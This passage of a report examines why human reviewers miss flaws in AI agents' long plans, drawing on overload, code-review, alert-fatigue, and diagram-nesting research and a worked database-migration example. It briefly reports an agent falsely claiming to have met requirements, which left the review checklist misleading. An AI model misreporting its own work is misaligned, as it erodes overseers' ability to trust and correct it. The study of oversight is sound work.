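These counts are also calculated from the published results. They are more discouraging than the percentages because the combined display did not, on balance, reduce wrong approvals. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people had rejected with the ordinary display.

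Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. They treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. For accuracy, g was 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the data are compatible with anything from a medium loss to a large gain. For confidence when approving wrong answers, g was 0.85. Average confidence rose from between "somewhat" and "moderately" confident to nearly "quite confident".

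The green ticks may be part of the problem. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and miss an error elsewhere. Confirming some parts of a plan gives a reviewer some reason to feel more confident, but not about the parts they haven't checked.

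The confidence result needs a larger trial before anyone relies on its size. Its interval, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero, and it is based on 22 judgments, some of which may have come from the same person. The time saving is less certain, since its interval includes zero. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

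The unnoticed price estimates and the written explanations that appeal to a reasonable process show that these failures happen and suggest how. A study of twelve people is too small to establish how common they are among users in general, or which display is best.

None of the three studies measured how well people review a plan that is awaiting approval. Participants in the first could edit the plan, but the researchers scored the final result. Participants in the other two saw only finished runs. A high-level plan probably gives the same false reassurance as a flowchart of completed work, since both present the main steps without the details of carrying them out. Reviewing a plan may even be harder than reviewing a finished run, because a plan has no answer or screenshots to check.

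Some of the missing information doesn't exist yet when the reviewer reads the plan. The agent had no reason to estimate the youth price until it failed to find one. But the plan could have covered that case with a line such as "Look up the youth price, and ask if it isn't listed".

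## What happens when the detail exceeds the reviewer's attention

A line such as "ask if it isn't listed" helps the reviewer, but an agent could add one for every price, file and permission that its plan depends on. If it added one to each of the 100 actions in the database plan, the reviewer would have to read 200 lines, or 100 minutes of reading at 30 seconds a line. Past some length, adding even a useful line makes the approval less reliable, because reading it takes attention away from the other lines.

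Researchers call this information overload. Decisions improve as people receive more information, up to a point, and then get worse. *Dealing with information overload*, a review of the research, cites a representative German survey in which 22.5% of respondents named overload as one of their most frequent stressors. But how overloaded people feel doesn't reliably show how well they decide. In a 1974 experiment on managing production, Chervany and Dickson found that people with more raw data had higher costs but were more confident in their decisions.

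### The inverted U and its critics

Decision quality is said to rise and then fall as the amount of information increases, forming an upside-down U on a graph. In *A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations*, Eppler and Mengis (2003) reviewed 97 articles and traced this curve to work that Schroder, Driver and Streufert published in 1967. In an earlier experiment, Streufert and Schroder gave groups different amounts of information while they played a tactical game about invading an island. They counted how many of each group's decisions were based on one another, and this number rose and then fell as the information increased.

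The game didn't directly measure decision quality, because a group can connect many decisions and still make bad ones, but Eppler and Mengis label the vertical axis "decision accuracy". They also call the curve "finally confirmed", which seems too confident given that they name several of its critics. One critic, J. Edward Russo, reanalyzed an early experiment in which more information seemed to lead shoppers to worse purchases, and concluded the opposite. Hahn and colleagues later found that more information kept improving decisions unless people were under time pressure, in which case decision quality followed the inverted U. In other experiments, performance got worse from the start as information increased.

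*Informational stress in cognitive systems*, a more recent review, uses the curve only as a qualitative guideline, because the curve's shape depends on the task, the person and the kind of information. A designer therefore can't use it to determine how many lines a plan should have.

The accounting researcher Errol Iselin argued that every fact takes attention, but only relevant facts reduce uncertainty. Each irrelevant fact, including the first, should therefore make decisions worse. Most of the 100 actions in the database plan are irrelevant to the lost accounts, but the reviewer can't skip them without knowing which ones they are.

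A similar dispute concerns choice overload, the idea that people choose worse, or don't choose at all, when they have too many options. In 2010, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd combined 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between experiments. In 2015, Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman analyzed 99 results and argued that such an average hides a real effect. They found overload when the options were complex, the task was difficult, or people were unsure what they wanted, and its size also depended on the person's goal. The second analysis seems more useful for plans, which are often complex, but a reviewer usually judges one plan rather than choosing among several.

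### Larger code changes get thinner reviews

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, analyzed 330,343 pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) from 182 projects. With each additional file in a pull request, the odds that a given file would receive any comment fell by about 8.7%. If that rate held, ten more files would lower the odds by about 60%.

A file without comments may be correct, so Rahman and colleagues also looked at which files later needed a bug fix. The share was over 60% in pull requests with two or three files, 35.1% in those with ten, and over 59% in those with 20 or more. The researchers suggest that reviewers get too little context from a very small change and have too little attention for each file in a very large one.

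This resembles the inverted U, but there are other explanations. A two-file change may often be a repair to code that was already breaking, and such code will probably break again. The measure of bugs is also loose, with more than half of all files counted as buggy. The overall association with size is weak (Cramér's V of 0.095, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one). Rahman and colleagues warn against treating ten files as an ideal.

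Other studies support the concern about large changes. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study of Microsoft's review records in which Bosu and colleagues found that the share of useful comments falls as a change touches more files. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one. Nine factors distinguished the two groups, and the best predictor was the number of directories a change touched. The more directories it touched, the less likely reviewers were to catch the defect (odds ratio 0.76, where 1 means no association).

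The number of directories a change touches is probably a better indicator of how hard a plan is to review than the number of lines, because a change across many directories requires the reviewer to understand many parts of a system. But these are all correlations, and changes that touch many directories may contain subtler defects. They don't provide a safe maximum either. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) reports several findings that reviews of smaller changes are more effective, but also reports that there is very little quantitative guidance on size.

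Reviews might get worse as plans get longer because the reviewer runs out of time, struggles to pick out the important line from similar ones, or stops trying. Extra time would help with the first problem but might do little for the other two.

### When time runs out

A reviewer with 12 minutes for the database plan can read 24 of its 100 actions at 30 seconds each. They will read action 23, which leaves out the archived accounts, but never reach action 95, which deletes the snapshots. Some researchers define overload as a task that needs more processing time than a person has. The experiment by Hahn and colleagues supports this mechanism most clearly, because the decline appeared only under time pressure. The Chromium OS study also found that longer reviews were more likely to catch a security defect.

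When reviewers don't finish, or rush the end, what they check depends partly on the order of the material. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan and colleagues gave developers a code change with two planted defects in five files of 44 to 63 lines each, and renamed the files to vary where the defects appeared in the list. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, the 106 participants were 64% more likely to detect a defect in the first file than in the last, and spent significantly less time on later files. The change was only about 250 lines in total, so attention may start to decline well before a document looks long.

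The difference is much smaller in the records of real projects. Rahman and colleagues found that 56.7% of files listed first later needed a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of files listed 30th. Only pull requests with at least 30 files have a 30th file, so this comparison mixes the effects of position and size. The controlled experiment is better evidence that order matters, though it can't show whether people lacked time, got tired or felt they had done enough.

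### When the important line looks like the others

A reviewer may also read every line and still not notice the one that matters. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) reports the best-known experiments on this problem. Participants predicted apartment prices with help from a statistical model. They all saw the same apartments and estimates, but only some saw how the model calculated each price, for example by adding $350,000 for every bathroom.

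The model greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it valued each bathroom without considering the number of bedrooms. People who could see the calculation stayed closer to the model's price than people who could not, even though they might have been expected to notice the mistake.

| Experiment | People recruited | What changed | Did seeing the calculation make people correct the mistake less? |
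|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before seeing the model | No difference found |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning; no difference found with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the calculation distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. The fourth experiment supports this, since the disadvantage largely disappeared when people saw a message that the combination was unusual. The third experiment also fits this explanation, because people who priced the apartment themselves had already looked closely at it. But that experiment also changed the numbers on the screen when people gave their final answer, which could have raised or lowered their estimates.

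It is less clear that the amount of information was the problem. Some participants saw a calculation with two features and others saw one with eight, and the number of features had no strong effect on whether they corrected the mistake. Perhaps any visible calculation, even one with only two features, draws attention away from the apartment or makes the answer look more credible. Participants who saw the eight-feature calculation did worst on ordinary apartments in the first two experiments, but the researchers looked for that pattern only after seeing the data.

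Explanations can persuade people of a wrong answer. In *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024), people judged a system that turns ordinary questions into database queries. Those given the most detailed explanations complained about the length and found it hard to tell which results were correct. The explanations also seemed to convince some of them that wrong answers were right.

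In a later experiment, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020, *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*) had 796 people look at explanations of two pricing models and pick the more accurate model. The number of features made no detectable difference. This casts doubt on the general idea that shorter explanations are better, but it isn't a failed replication of the result about unusual apartments, because participants didn't have to notice a mistake about a particular apartment. The evidence for that result therefore still comes mainly from the original four experiments, three of which found it.

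The warning suggests that if the agent identifies action 95 as an irreversible deletion, highlighting it might help the reviewer more than removing 50 routine lines around it.

### When the reviewer stops trying

Reading a plan carefully takes far more effort than clicking to approve it. Suppose 2% of an agent's long plans contain a serious flaw, and a reviewer who reads all 100 actions has a 40% chance of finding it. On average, the reviewer will find one flaw in every 125 plans, after about 104 hours of reading. That may be well worth it to a company that could lose its customer records, but it probably won't feel worthwhile to a reviewer who has other work and has read 60 plans without finding anything.

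People do seem to weigh effort this way. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which a total of 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was sometimes wrong, and the researchers measured how often people accepted it anyway. Explanations reduced this on hard mazes but not on easy ones, because checking an explanation was much less work than solving a hard maze. Explanations that were easier to check helped more, and people accepted less wrong advice when a correct answer paid more.

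This is good evidence that effort and reward affect checking. But anyone can check a route through a maze by following it to see whether it reaches the exit, while a reviewer may be unable to check a plan however hard they try. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes this problem among 36 people supervising an AI coding agent. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they were about equally confident whether or not they had caught the problem. They were still trying, so paying them more might only have led them to run more of the wrong tests.

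Hospitals and clinics have struggled for years with alert fatigue, in which clinicians dismiss computer warnings. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, their software issued about 1.27 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine or order a test. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient within the year.

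Ancker and colleagues attribute both results to overload, since a useful reminder is harder to pick out when many others contain little new information. Clinicians also seem to learn which reminders aren't worth reading. Once they had dismissed a reminder, they dismissed its repeats 88% of the time. Many of those dismissals were probably sensible, for instance when the patient had already refused the vaccine, but the researchers couldn't distinguish them from mistakes.

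Lack of time is a less likely explanation, because clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, although the number of patients is only a rough guide to how rushed a clinician was on a given day. Clinicians also did not simply get used to the reminders. Only one of six new reminders lost its effect after an early peak. It was for flu vaccines, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. An earlier study did find that doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Whether people tire of a prompt may therefore depend on what they are being prompted to do.

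In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one clinician reported no fatigue because the system's alerts weren't useful enough to rely on. A reviewer who approves every plan without reading it might also report that the workload is fine, so a company can't judge its review process by asking whether reviewers feel overloaded. Much the same concern applies to repeated permission prompts from an agent and to contracts that people accept unread.

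Medicine hasn't found a dependable remedy for alert fatigue. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a July 2026 review, still calls it the central challenge. Researchers have tried sorting alerts by severity, asking for a reason when a clinician dismisses a serious one, and suppressing alerts that a particular clinician tends to ignore, but they have shown only that each is feasible at single sites. Suppression seems the riskiest of these for plans, because a line the reviewer usually ignores may matter this time.

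### Environmental statements and aircraft safety cases

Institutions can make overload worse when they reward writers for including everything. Since 1970, US federal agencies have had to prepare an environmental impact statement before approving a major project, such as a mine or a highway, that could significantly affect the environment. Rules from 1978 set a normal maximum of 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex projects. But the final statements issued from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, with a median of 447, according to a count by the White House Council on Environmental Quality.

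Opponents of a project can sue an agency for leaving a topic out, but hardly for giving readers too much to read, so agencies have good reason to add pages. In 2023, Congress wrote the limits of 150 and 300 pages into law but excluded citations and appendices, so an agency can comply by moving analysis into an appendix. Officials then have less to read, which may help them if the agency chooses well what to keep in the main text, but a consequential detail in an appendix is as hard to find as before.

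In 2025, the Supreme Court addressed this incentive by telling judges to defer to agencies on how long and detailed a statement should be. It reversed a lower court, which had rejected the approval of an 88-mile railway in Utah partly because a statement of more than 3,600 pages included too little about the oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage elsewhere. The Council on Environmental Quality also withdrew its government-wide rules that year, though the page limits in the 2023 law remain. Page counts measure only length, so none of this shows that officials made worse decisions as the statements grew.

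The Nimrod case shows more ways a reader's review can go wrong. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot-air duct, a danger created by placing the fuel and hot-air systems close together. The aircraft had a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review (2009), concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

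Haddon-Cave criticized military safety cases in general as too long, repetitive and full of impenetrable detail. He wrote that contractors had an interest in bulk because it justified their invoices and impressed the recipient. But the Nimrod's safety case had a more serious fault than length. The contractor, BAE Systems, had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and a shorter document with the same analysis would have had the same gaps. People on all sides also assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service was safe anyway, which gave them little reason to read closely.

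He proposed replacing these documents with short "Risk Cases", written largely in-house rather than by contractors. People who helped write such a document already know which hazards are still open, so they rely less on the text to find them.

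## What nesting a plan helps and what it hinders

Most reviewers didn't help write the plan, so they have to find its hazards by reading. An expandable view is meant to make this manageable by showing a short version of the plan first and revealing the detail under a line on request. The database plan would open with its five stages. Clicking "Retire the old system" would reveal the five steps of stage 5, and clicking "Clear old storage" would reveal four actions, including action 95, which deletes the snapshots. The reviewer would read at most 14 lines to reach action 95, compared with 95 in a flat list.

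This way of opening lines, known as drill-down, saves reading only when the reviewer leaves the other lines closed. A reviewer who opens everything reads 130 lines, 30 more than in the flat list, because the stages and steps add their own lines. An expandable view therefore suits a reviewer who already knows where to look and will open the lines there.

### Overview, zoom and fisheye

Designers can combine a short version of a plan with a detailed one in several ways. An overview-plus-detail display shows both at once, for example with the five stages on the left and the actions of one stage on the right. A zooming display replaces one with the other, so a reviewer looking at the actions of stage 2 has to remember the other stages. A focus-plus-context display puts the detail inside the overview, for example by opening a line in place and pushing the lines below it down. Any of these displays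 can also highlight some lines and dim others.

The fisheye view is the best-known kind of focus plus context. Furnas (1986), in *Generalized Fisheye Views*, pointed out that people often represent their own neighbourhood in great detail but only the major landmarks further away, and proposed that computers display large programs and databases in the same way. Each item gets a score, its degree of interest, and the display shows only the items that score above some cut-off. As Jakobsen and Hornbæk explain, the score rises with the item's importance in the whole structure, wherever the reader happens to be looking, and falls with its distance from the reader's focus. In the simplest version:

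degree of interest = importance − distance from the focus

For the database plan, suppose the whole plan has an importance of 0, a stage −1, a step −2 and an action −3. Distance is the number of links between two items in the tree, so an action is one link from its step and two from its stage. If the reviewer is looking at action 23, the filter that leaves out archived accounts, the scores are as follows.

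| Item | How many | Importance | Distance | Degree of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole plan (its title) | 1 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Stage 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| The step that contains action 23 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −3 |
| Action 23 | 1 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| The other actions in that step | 3 | −3 | 2 | −5 |
| The other steps in stage 2 | 4 | −2 | 3 | −5 |
| The other stages | 4 | −1 | 4 | −5 |
| The remaining actions in stage 2 | 16 | −3 | 4 | −7 |
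| The steps in the other stages | 20 | −2 | 5 | −7 |
| The actions in the other stages | 80 | −3 | 6 | −9 |

If the display keeps everything that scores −5 or higher, the reviewer sees the title and 14 lines. An ordinary outline shows the same 14 lines after two clicks, so an outline with one open branch is already a simple fisheye view. Lowering the cut-off to −7 adds 36 lines, including "Clear old storage". Action 95 appears only at −9, when the display shows the entire plan.

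One remedy is to raise the importance of action 95. It is six links from the focus, so it needs an importance of 1, higher than that of the plan's title, to reach −5. An agent could give that importance to every irreversible action, and the reviewer would then see the deletion nine lines below the filter.

Another remedy is for the display to also count a link between any two actions that affect the same records when it measures distance. Actions 23 and 95 would then be one link apart, and action 95 would score −4. The agent had the information to record that link, since it relied on the snapshots when it left the archived accounts out of the copy. But it would have to record such links throughout the plan, and with too many of them, the display would treat half the plan as close to everything else.

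There isn't much evidence on which display works best. According to *Comparing Fisheye and Full-Zoom Techniques for Navigation of Hierarchically Clustered Networks* (1993), Furnas ran a modest usability study in which fisheye views did better than flat ones. But people navigating geographical maps did best with overview plus detail, particularly when comparing places. They found focus plus context relatively hard to use on a small display. Comparing places is closer to what the database hazard requires, although a map reader knows which places to compare.

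### Abstraction against fragmentation

Researchers who study business process diagrams have looked more closely at how nesting affects understanding. These diagrams use arrows and branching points to connect the activities in a process such as handling a complaint. When a diagram gets large, its author often moves some activities into sub-processes, each of which appears in the main diagram as a single box. A plan with steps under its stages has much the same structure.

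Early studies conflicted, and *Assessing the impact of hierarchy on model understandability* (Zugal, Pinggera and colleagues, 2012) proposed that nesting has two opposite effects. *Expressiveness and Understandability Considerations of Hierarchy in Declarative Business Process Models* (Zugal, Soffer and colleagues, 2015) calls them abstraction and fragmentation. Abstraction helps by hiding details irrelevant to the reader's question and making the overall pattern easier to see. Fragmentation is the extra effort of moving between parts and combining their contents.

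One example is the process of writing a scientific paper, drawn as a nested diagram and as a flat one. In the nested diagram, a reader can quickly see that the process consists of revising a paper until a journal accepts it, whereas in the flat diagram the reader first has to group the small activities mentally. But the nested diagram makes it harder to tell whether someone must work on a revision. The activity "Work on revision" is mandatory inside "Revise paper", but "Revise paper" is itself optional, so a reader who looks only inside the box will wrongly conclude that every paper has to be revised.

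The same mistake could easily happen with a plan. Suppose stage 3 of the database plan has a step called "Run extended checks if time allows", and one of the actions under it is "Compare the number of accounts in the two databases (required)". This comparison would expose the missing archived accounts. A reviewer who opens the step and sees "required" may be reassured, even though the agent can skip the whole step.

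Zugal and colleagues expect nesting to help little in a small diagram, and perhaps to do some harm. Moving anything into a separate part fragments a diagram of any size, but abstraction can hide little detail when there are only a dozen activities. Abstraction can help more in a large diagram. This account is plausible, but because it includes two opposing effects, it can fit almost any result after the fact. To test it, researchers have to predict which effect will be stronger, and Zugal and colleagues acknowledge that it still needs such tests.

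### Questions within one part and across two

If the account is right, a divided diagram should make questions about one part easy to answer and questions that span several parts harder. Schreiber, Abbad-Andaloussi and Weber (2024), in *On the cognitive and behavioral effects of abstraction and fragmentation*, tested this with 46 people, mostly students and researchers, while tracking their eye movements. The process dealt with shipping containers and had 41 activities in six parts. Participants could open only one part at a time.

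Each participant judged eight statements about pairs of activities, such as that one had to come before the other or that both could happen at the same time. The two activities were in the same part for four of the statements and in different parts for the other four.

| Average result | Both activities in one part | Activities in two parts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 97.8% | 73.9% |
| Time per question | 54 s | 118 s |
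| Rated difficulty (0 to 4) | 0.62 | 1.89 |
| Time until the person had looked at both activities | 28 s | 45 s |
| Time from then until the answer | 25 s | 78 s |

(The last two rows leave out two people whose eyes the device could not follow.)

The 73.9% is lower than it may seem, because guessing alone would get half the answers right. Twenty-nine people did worse on the questions across two parts than on the other kind, 17 did equally well on both, and nobody did better. Pupil measurements also indicated a higher mental load.

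About three quarters of the extra time came after people had looked at both activities. They took 17 seconds longer to find the activities and 53 seconds longer to work out how the two were related. A search box or a link from action 23 to action 95 would therefore probably remove only the smaller part of the extra time.

However, the experiment compared two kinds of question, not a divided diagram with an undivided one. Questions about distant activities may be harder in any diagram. The notation probably also added to the difference. Arrows showed the order of activities within a part, but between parts people had to infer the order from the condition of an object. For example, they had to work out that no one can scan a container until a forklift has lifted it. The parts also lay side by side, not inside one another. Schreiber and colleagues think it reasonable to extend the result to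 nested diagrams, but they did not test this assumption.

The experimenters also told participants to treat each question separately and not to try to understand the whole process. This made it easier to separate searching from reasoning, but a careful reviewer would try to understand the whole plan. Someone who had spent half an hour on it might find it easier to relate two of its parts than the participants did.

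### What happens without the nesting

Turetken, Dikici and colleagues (2019) compared nested diagrams with flat ones in *The Influence of Using Collapsed Sub-processes and Groups on the Understandability*. They used two real processes from a large company, each with nearly 50 activities and more than 120 elements in total, including branching points and other symbols. Sixty of the company's employees and 140 graduate students took part. Each person saw one process in one form and the other in a different form, and answered nine questions about each process.

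One form was completely flat. Another was flat but had outlines around groups of related activities. In the nested form, the main diagram showed each sub-process only as a box, with its contents in a separate diagram. Readers on a computer opened that diagram by moving the mouse over the box, while readers on paper had to look at another sheet.

On average, people answered 5.59 of the nine questions correctly with the flat diagram, 5.48 with the outlined one and 5.17 with the nested one. These differences were not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in correct answers per hour. But people rated the flat diagram easier to understand than the nested one.

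The results by type of question are harder to reconcile with the theory. Turetken and colleagues found that people did significantly worse with the nested diagram than with either flat one when the answer lay inside a single sub-process. In theory, nesting should help most on these questions, because it hides everything else. There was no significant difference on questions that required both the main diagram and one or more sub-processes, although fragmentation should have made these harder with the nested diagram.

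They suggest that the effort of browsing outweighed the benefit of a simpler picture, and that people may need to see where a sub-process fits to understand it. A reader of the nested diagram also has to guess from a box's name whether the answer is inside. The database plan has the same problem, since nothing in the name "Select the records to copy" suggests archived accounts.

The two experiments suggest that questions spanning several parts are hard mainly because of the relation the reader has to work out, and that removing the nesting may not make them much easier. This reading is tentative because a nonsignificant result doesn't prove that two displays are equally good and because, unlike the database hazard, the mixed questions didn't necessarily require people to combine two separate sub-processes.

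Earlier comparisons, which Turetken and colleagues summarize, are no more consistent. Reijers and colleagues tested 28 consultants on two real processes and found that nesting helped with the one that had more sub-processes and made no difference with the other. In an experiment by Zugal's group with only nine people, nesting reduced the effort that people reported but did not increase the number of correct answers. In a series of experiments on diagrams of software behaviour, Cruz-Lemus and colleagues found no consistent effect of nesting itself. However, they found that understanding got worse as the levels became deeper, and two other groups later confirmed this.

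Nesting did not help with the large diagrams in Turetken's experiments, so a diagram's size alone doesn't determine whether nesting helps. How the diagram's author divides the process may matter more. Johannsen and colleagues found that people understood nested diagrams better when the division followed a published set of conditions for good decomposition, but they did not include a flat diagram for comparison.

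Experts' preferences can also mislead. Figl and colleagues asked 15 specialists in process diagrams, who preferred sub-processes in separate diagrams to sub-processes opened in place. Separate diagrams are close to the nested form that did worst on questions about a single sub-process, and Turetken and colleagues recommend the outlined diagram instead. A plan display could do something similar by printing all 25 steps under stage headings, so that the reviewer sees the grouping without opening anything.

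### How large should each part be?

Guidelines for the size of a sub-process in a process diagram vary widely. Zugal and colleagues cite recommendations of 5 to 7 elements, 5 to 15, and up to 50. Dividing the 100 actions of the database plan would give 15 to 20 parts under the first, 7 to 20 under the second, and as few as two under the third. Diagram elements include branching points as well as activities, so the guidelines apply only roughly to lines of text.

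None of these sizes would put the filter (action 23) and the deletion (action 95) in the same part, because a part made of consecutive actions would need at least 73 of them to contain both. Changing the size of the parts can make each one easier to read, but it doesn't show how stage 2 and stage 5 are related.

Nesting can still help a reviewer who already suspects that the filter and the deletion are related. With only those two steps open, the plan takes up 23 lines and the deletion is 15 lines below the filter, compared with 72 in the flat list, so both would probably fit on one screen. The view must let two branches stay open at once, because otherwise opening stage 5 closes stage 2 and the reviewer has to remember the filter. A reviewer who doesn't suspect the relation has no reason to open this pair of steps out of the 300 possible pairs.

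The agent could also divide the plan by subject instead of by time. Schreiber and colleagues describe diagrams with a separate part for a concern, such as privacy or security, that affects many parts of a process. For the database plan, a second view called "What happens to customer records" might list every action that copies, changes or deletes them. Actions 23 and 95 would both be on that list, perhaps only a few lines apart. The agent would have to choose the subjects well, since a view about passwords or network traffic would leave the two actions as far apart as before.

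Schreiber and colleagues suggest other aids, such as links between parts, a chatbot that answers questions about their dependencies, and simulation of the whole process. They note that nobody has established how much links help. Simulation looks the most promising for this hazard, because a trial run on a few test accounts, one of them archived, would show that the archived one disappears. The reviewer would then need to understand only one result instead of combining several facts from different parts of the plan.

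### Merging and splitting an agent's steps

The process diagrams in these studies were fixed, but a person reviewing an agent's plan may be able to change its level of detail. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AMBIPOM, a prototype built for this purpose. It displays the plan as boxes connected by arrows. Each box is a task for a specialized AI agent, such as one that searches the web or does arithmetic, and each arrow means that one task uses the result of another.

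Users can merge several boxes into one or split one box into several, either by hand or by asking a language model to do it. Merging replaces several instructions with one and leaves the agent to decide the rest, so a user who merges boxes to shorten a plan gives up some control over how the agent does the work. In an expandable view, by contrast, opening or closing a line shows or hides the actions beneath it without changing them.

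Thirteen people from one industrial research laboratory tried AMBIPOM and a basic version. In the basic version, they could add, edit and delete boxes and arrows, or comment on the whole plan. AMBIPOM also let them merge and split boxes, and comment on a selected part. With each version, they tried to correct plans for four questions, such as how many chapters the Harry Potter books have on average, and get the right answers.

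| Average result | Basic version | AMBIPOM |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Essential steps present in the final plan (out of 3) | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Minutes per question | 8.16 | 8.26 |
| Reported mental effort of editing by hand or by merging and splitting (higher means more) | 4.39 | 3.92 |

The researchers had expected the additional tools to produce better plans, but the tools did not. The difference in correct answers, 37 against 33 out of 52, could easily be chance, and He and colleagues didn't test it for significance. The reduction in effort is also small. These plans were short, so under Zugal's account, we would expect little benefit from grouping their steps.

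Participants liked having a language model merge and split boxes, and seven of the 13 preferred this method for changing a plan's structure. Several combined methods, first asking for a broad revision in words and then fixing details by hand. One compared asking for a revision of the entire plan to rolling dice and worried that it would ruin what was already there. Ten of the 13 usually inspected the plan before running it. But as the session went on, people got tired, checked less, and accepted results that looked plausible. Their trust in the automatic tools also grew.

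He and colleagues also tested how well a language model could repair plans they had deliberately damaged. On a set of maths problems, the repaired plans gave the right answer 84% of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan. This fell to 54.5% when the model received only the selected part and had to keep its connections to the rest unchanged, and was 65.7% when the model could also see the rest of the plan.

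How much accuracy the model lost by seeing only the selected part of the plan depended on the type of repair. When it had to write a new description of a single task, it did about as well with the selected part (90%) as with the whole plan (86%). When it had to add a missing task, accuracy fell from 86% with the whole plan to 13% with the selected part. This resembles the gap between local and spanning questions in Schreiber's experiment, though a language model and a human reader may fail for different reasons. The result suggests that reviewers who ask an agent to change one stage of a plan should also recheck the stages connected to it.

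He and colleagues conclude that people need more help checking a revision than making it. They suggest that the display preview how an edit would change the connections to the rest of the plan, and warn about unconnected tasks and tasks whose inputs don't match. These warnings would catch some broken plans, but probably not the database plan, because actions 23 and 95 both have the inputs they need and the agent can run them without an error.

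## Where limited attention should go

Automatic warnings would miss the combination of actions 23 and 95, so a person has to find it. In an expandable view, that person must choose which stages to open, and opening all five takes 50 minutes. Two models compare the effort of reading with the harm it might prevent. Value of information helps a reviewer decide which stages to open, and rational inattention explains why a sensible reviewer might open none.

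### What a branch is worth

The value of a piece of information is how much it improves a decision on average. Information that couldn't change the decision has no value, however interesting it is. For a branch of a plan with one possible harm, the rule is:

open the branch if p × d × L > the cost of reading it

Here p is the chance that the branch contains the harmful detail, d is the chance that a reviewer would spot it, and L is the loss if nobody does. The rule assumes that a reviewer who spots the harm can prevent it without any loss. If the repair causes a loss of its own, the reviewer should subtract that from L. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that AI agents reveal more detail only where the expected benefit is worth the user's attention.

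Suppose a stage of the database plan costs $20 to read, which is ten minutes of a reviewer's time at $120 an hour. The other numbers in this table are also invented.

| What the reviewer opens | p | d | L | Value (p × d × L) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 10% | 0.6 | $100 | $6 | $20 |
| Stage 4 | 2% | 0.6 | $50,000 | $600 | $20 |
| Stage 2 only | 1% | 0 | $100,000 | $0 | $20 |
| Stage 5 only | 1% | 0 | $100,000 | $0 | $20 |
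| Stages 2 and 5 | 1% | 0.6 | $100,000 | $600 | $40 |

Stage 1, the survey of the old data, is five times as likely as stage 4 to contain a mistake, but the mistake would take only an hour or so to fix. In stage 4, swapping two actions of the cutover could lose customers' new entries. A reviewer should open stage 4 even if the chance of a mistake there is only 1 in 1,500, but should open stage 1 only if the chance is above 1 in 3.

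The last three rows concern the archived accounts. A reviewer can see the danger only by reading both stages together. One who estimates the value of opening each stage separately will therefore open neither, even though reading both is worth 15 times the effort it takes.

Reading the two stages in order can cost even less. Suppose one plan in ten leaves some records out in stage 2, and one in ten of those plans later deletes the only other copy. A reviewer who reads stage 2 first needs to read stage 5 only when records are missing, so the average cost is at most $22 instead of $40. But the reviewer has to plan ahead, because the only benefit of spending $20 on stage 2 is a better decision about whether to spend another $20 on stage 5.

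Checking combinations gets harder as the plan gets more detailed, since the five stages form only 10 pairs but the 100 actions form 4,950.

Reading all five stages costs $100 and is worth $1,206 if d stays at 0.6, for a net benefit of $1,106. Reading only stages 2, 4 and 5 gives a slightly higher net benefit of $1,140. But if the extra reading lowers d to 0.5, the net benefit of reading everything falls by $201 to $905, a loss much larger than the cost of the reviewer's time.

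### When a sensible reviewer approves unread

The value-of-information rule treats a branch as either read or unread, but reviewers can also skim. Rational inattention, an approach the economist Christopher Sims introduced in papers of 1998 and 2003, allows for this. It assumes that people choose what to learn and how thoroughly, and stop when learning more isn't worth the attention it takes.

As *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) notes, much of the work that followed Sims makes the cost proportional to the reduction in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the possibilities have probabilities P₁, P₂ and so on, their entropy is:

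H = −(P₁ ln P₁ + P₂ ln P₂ + …)

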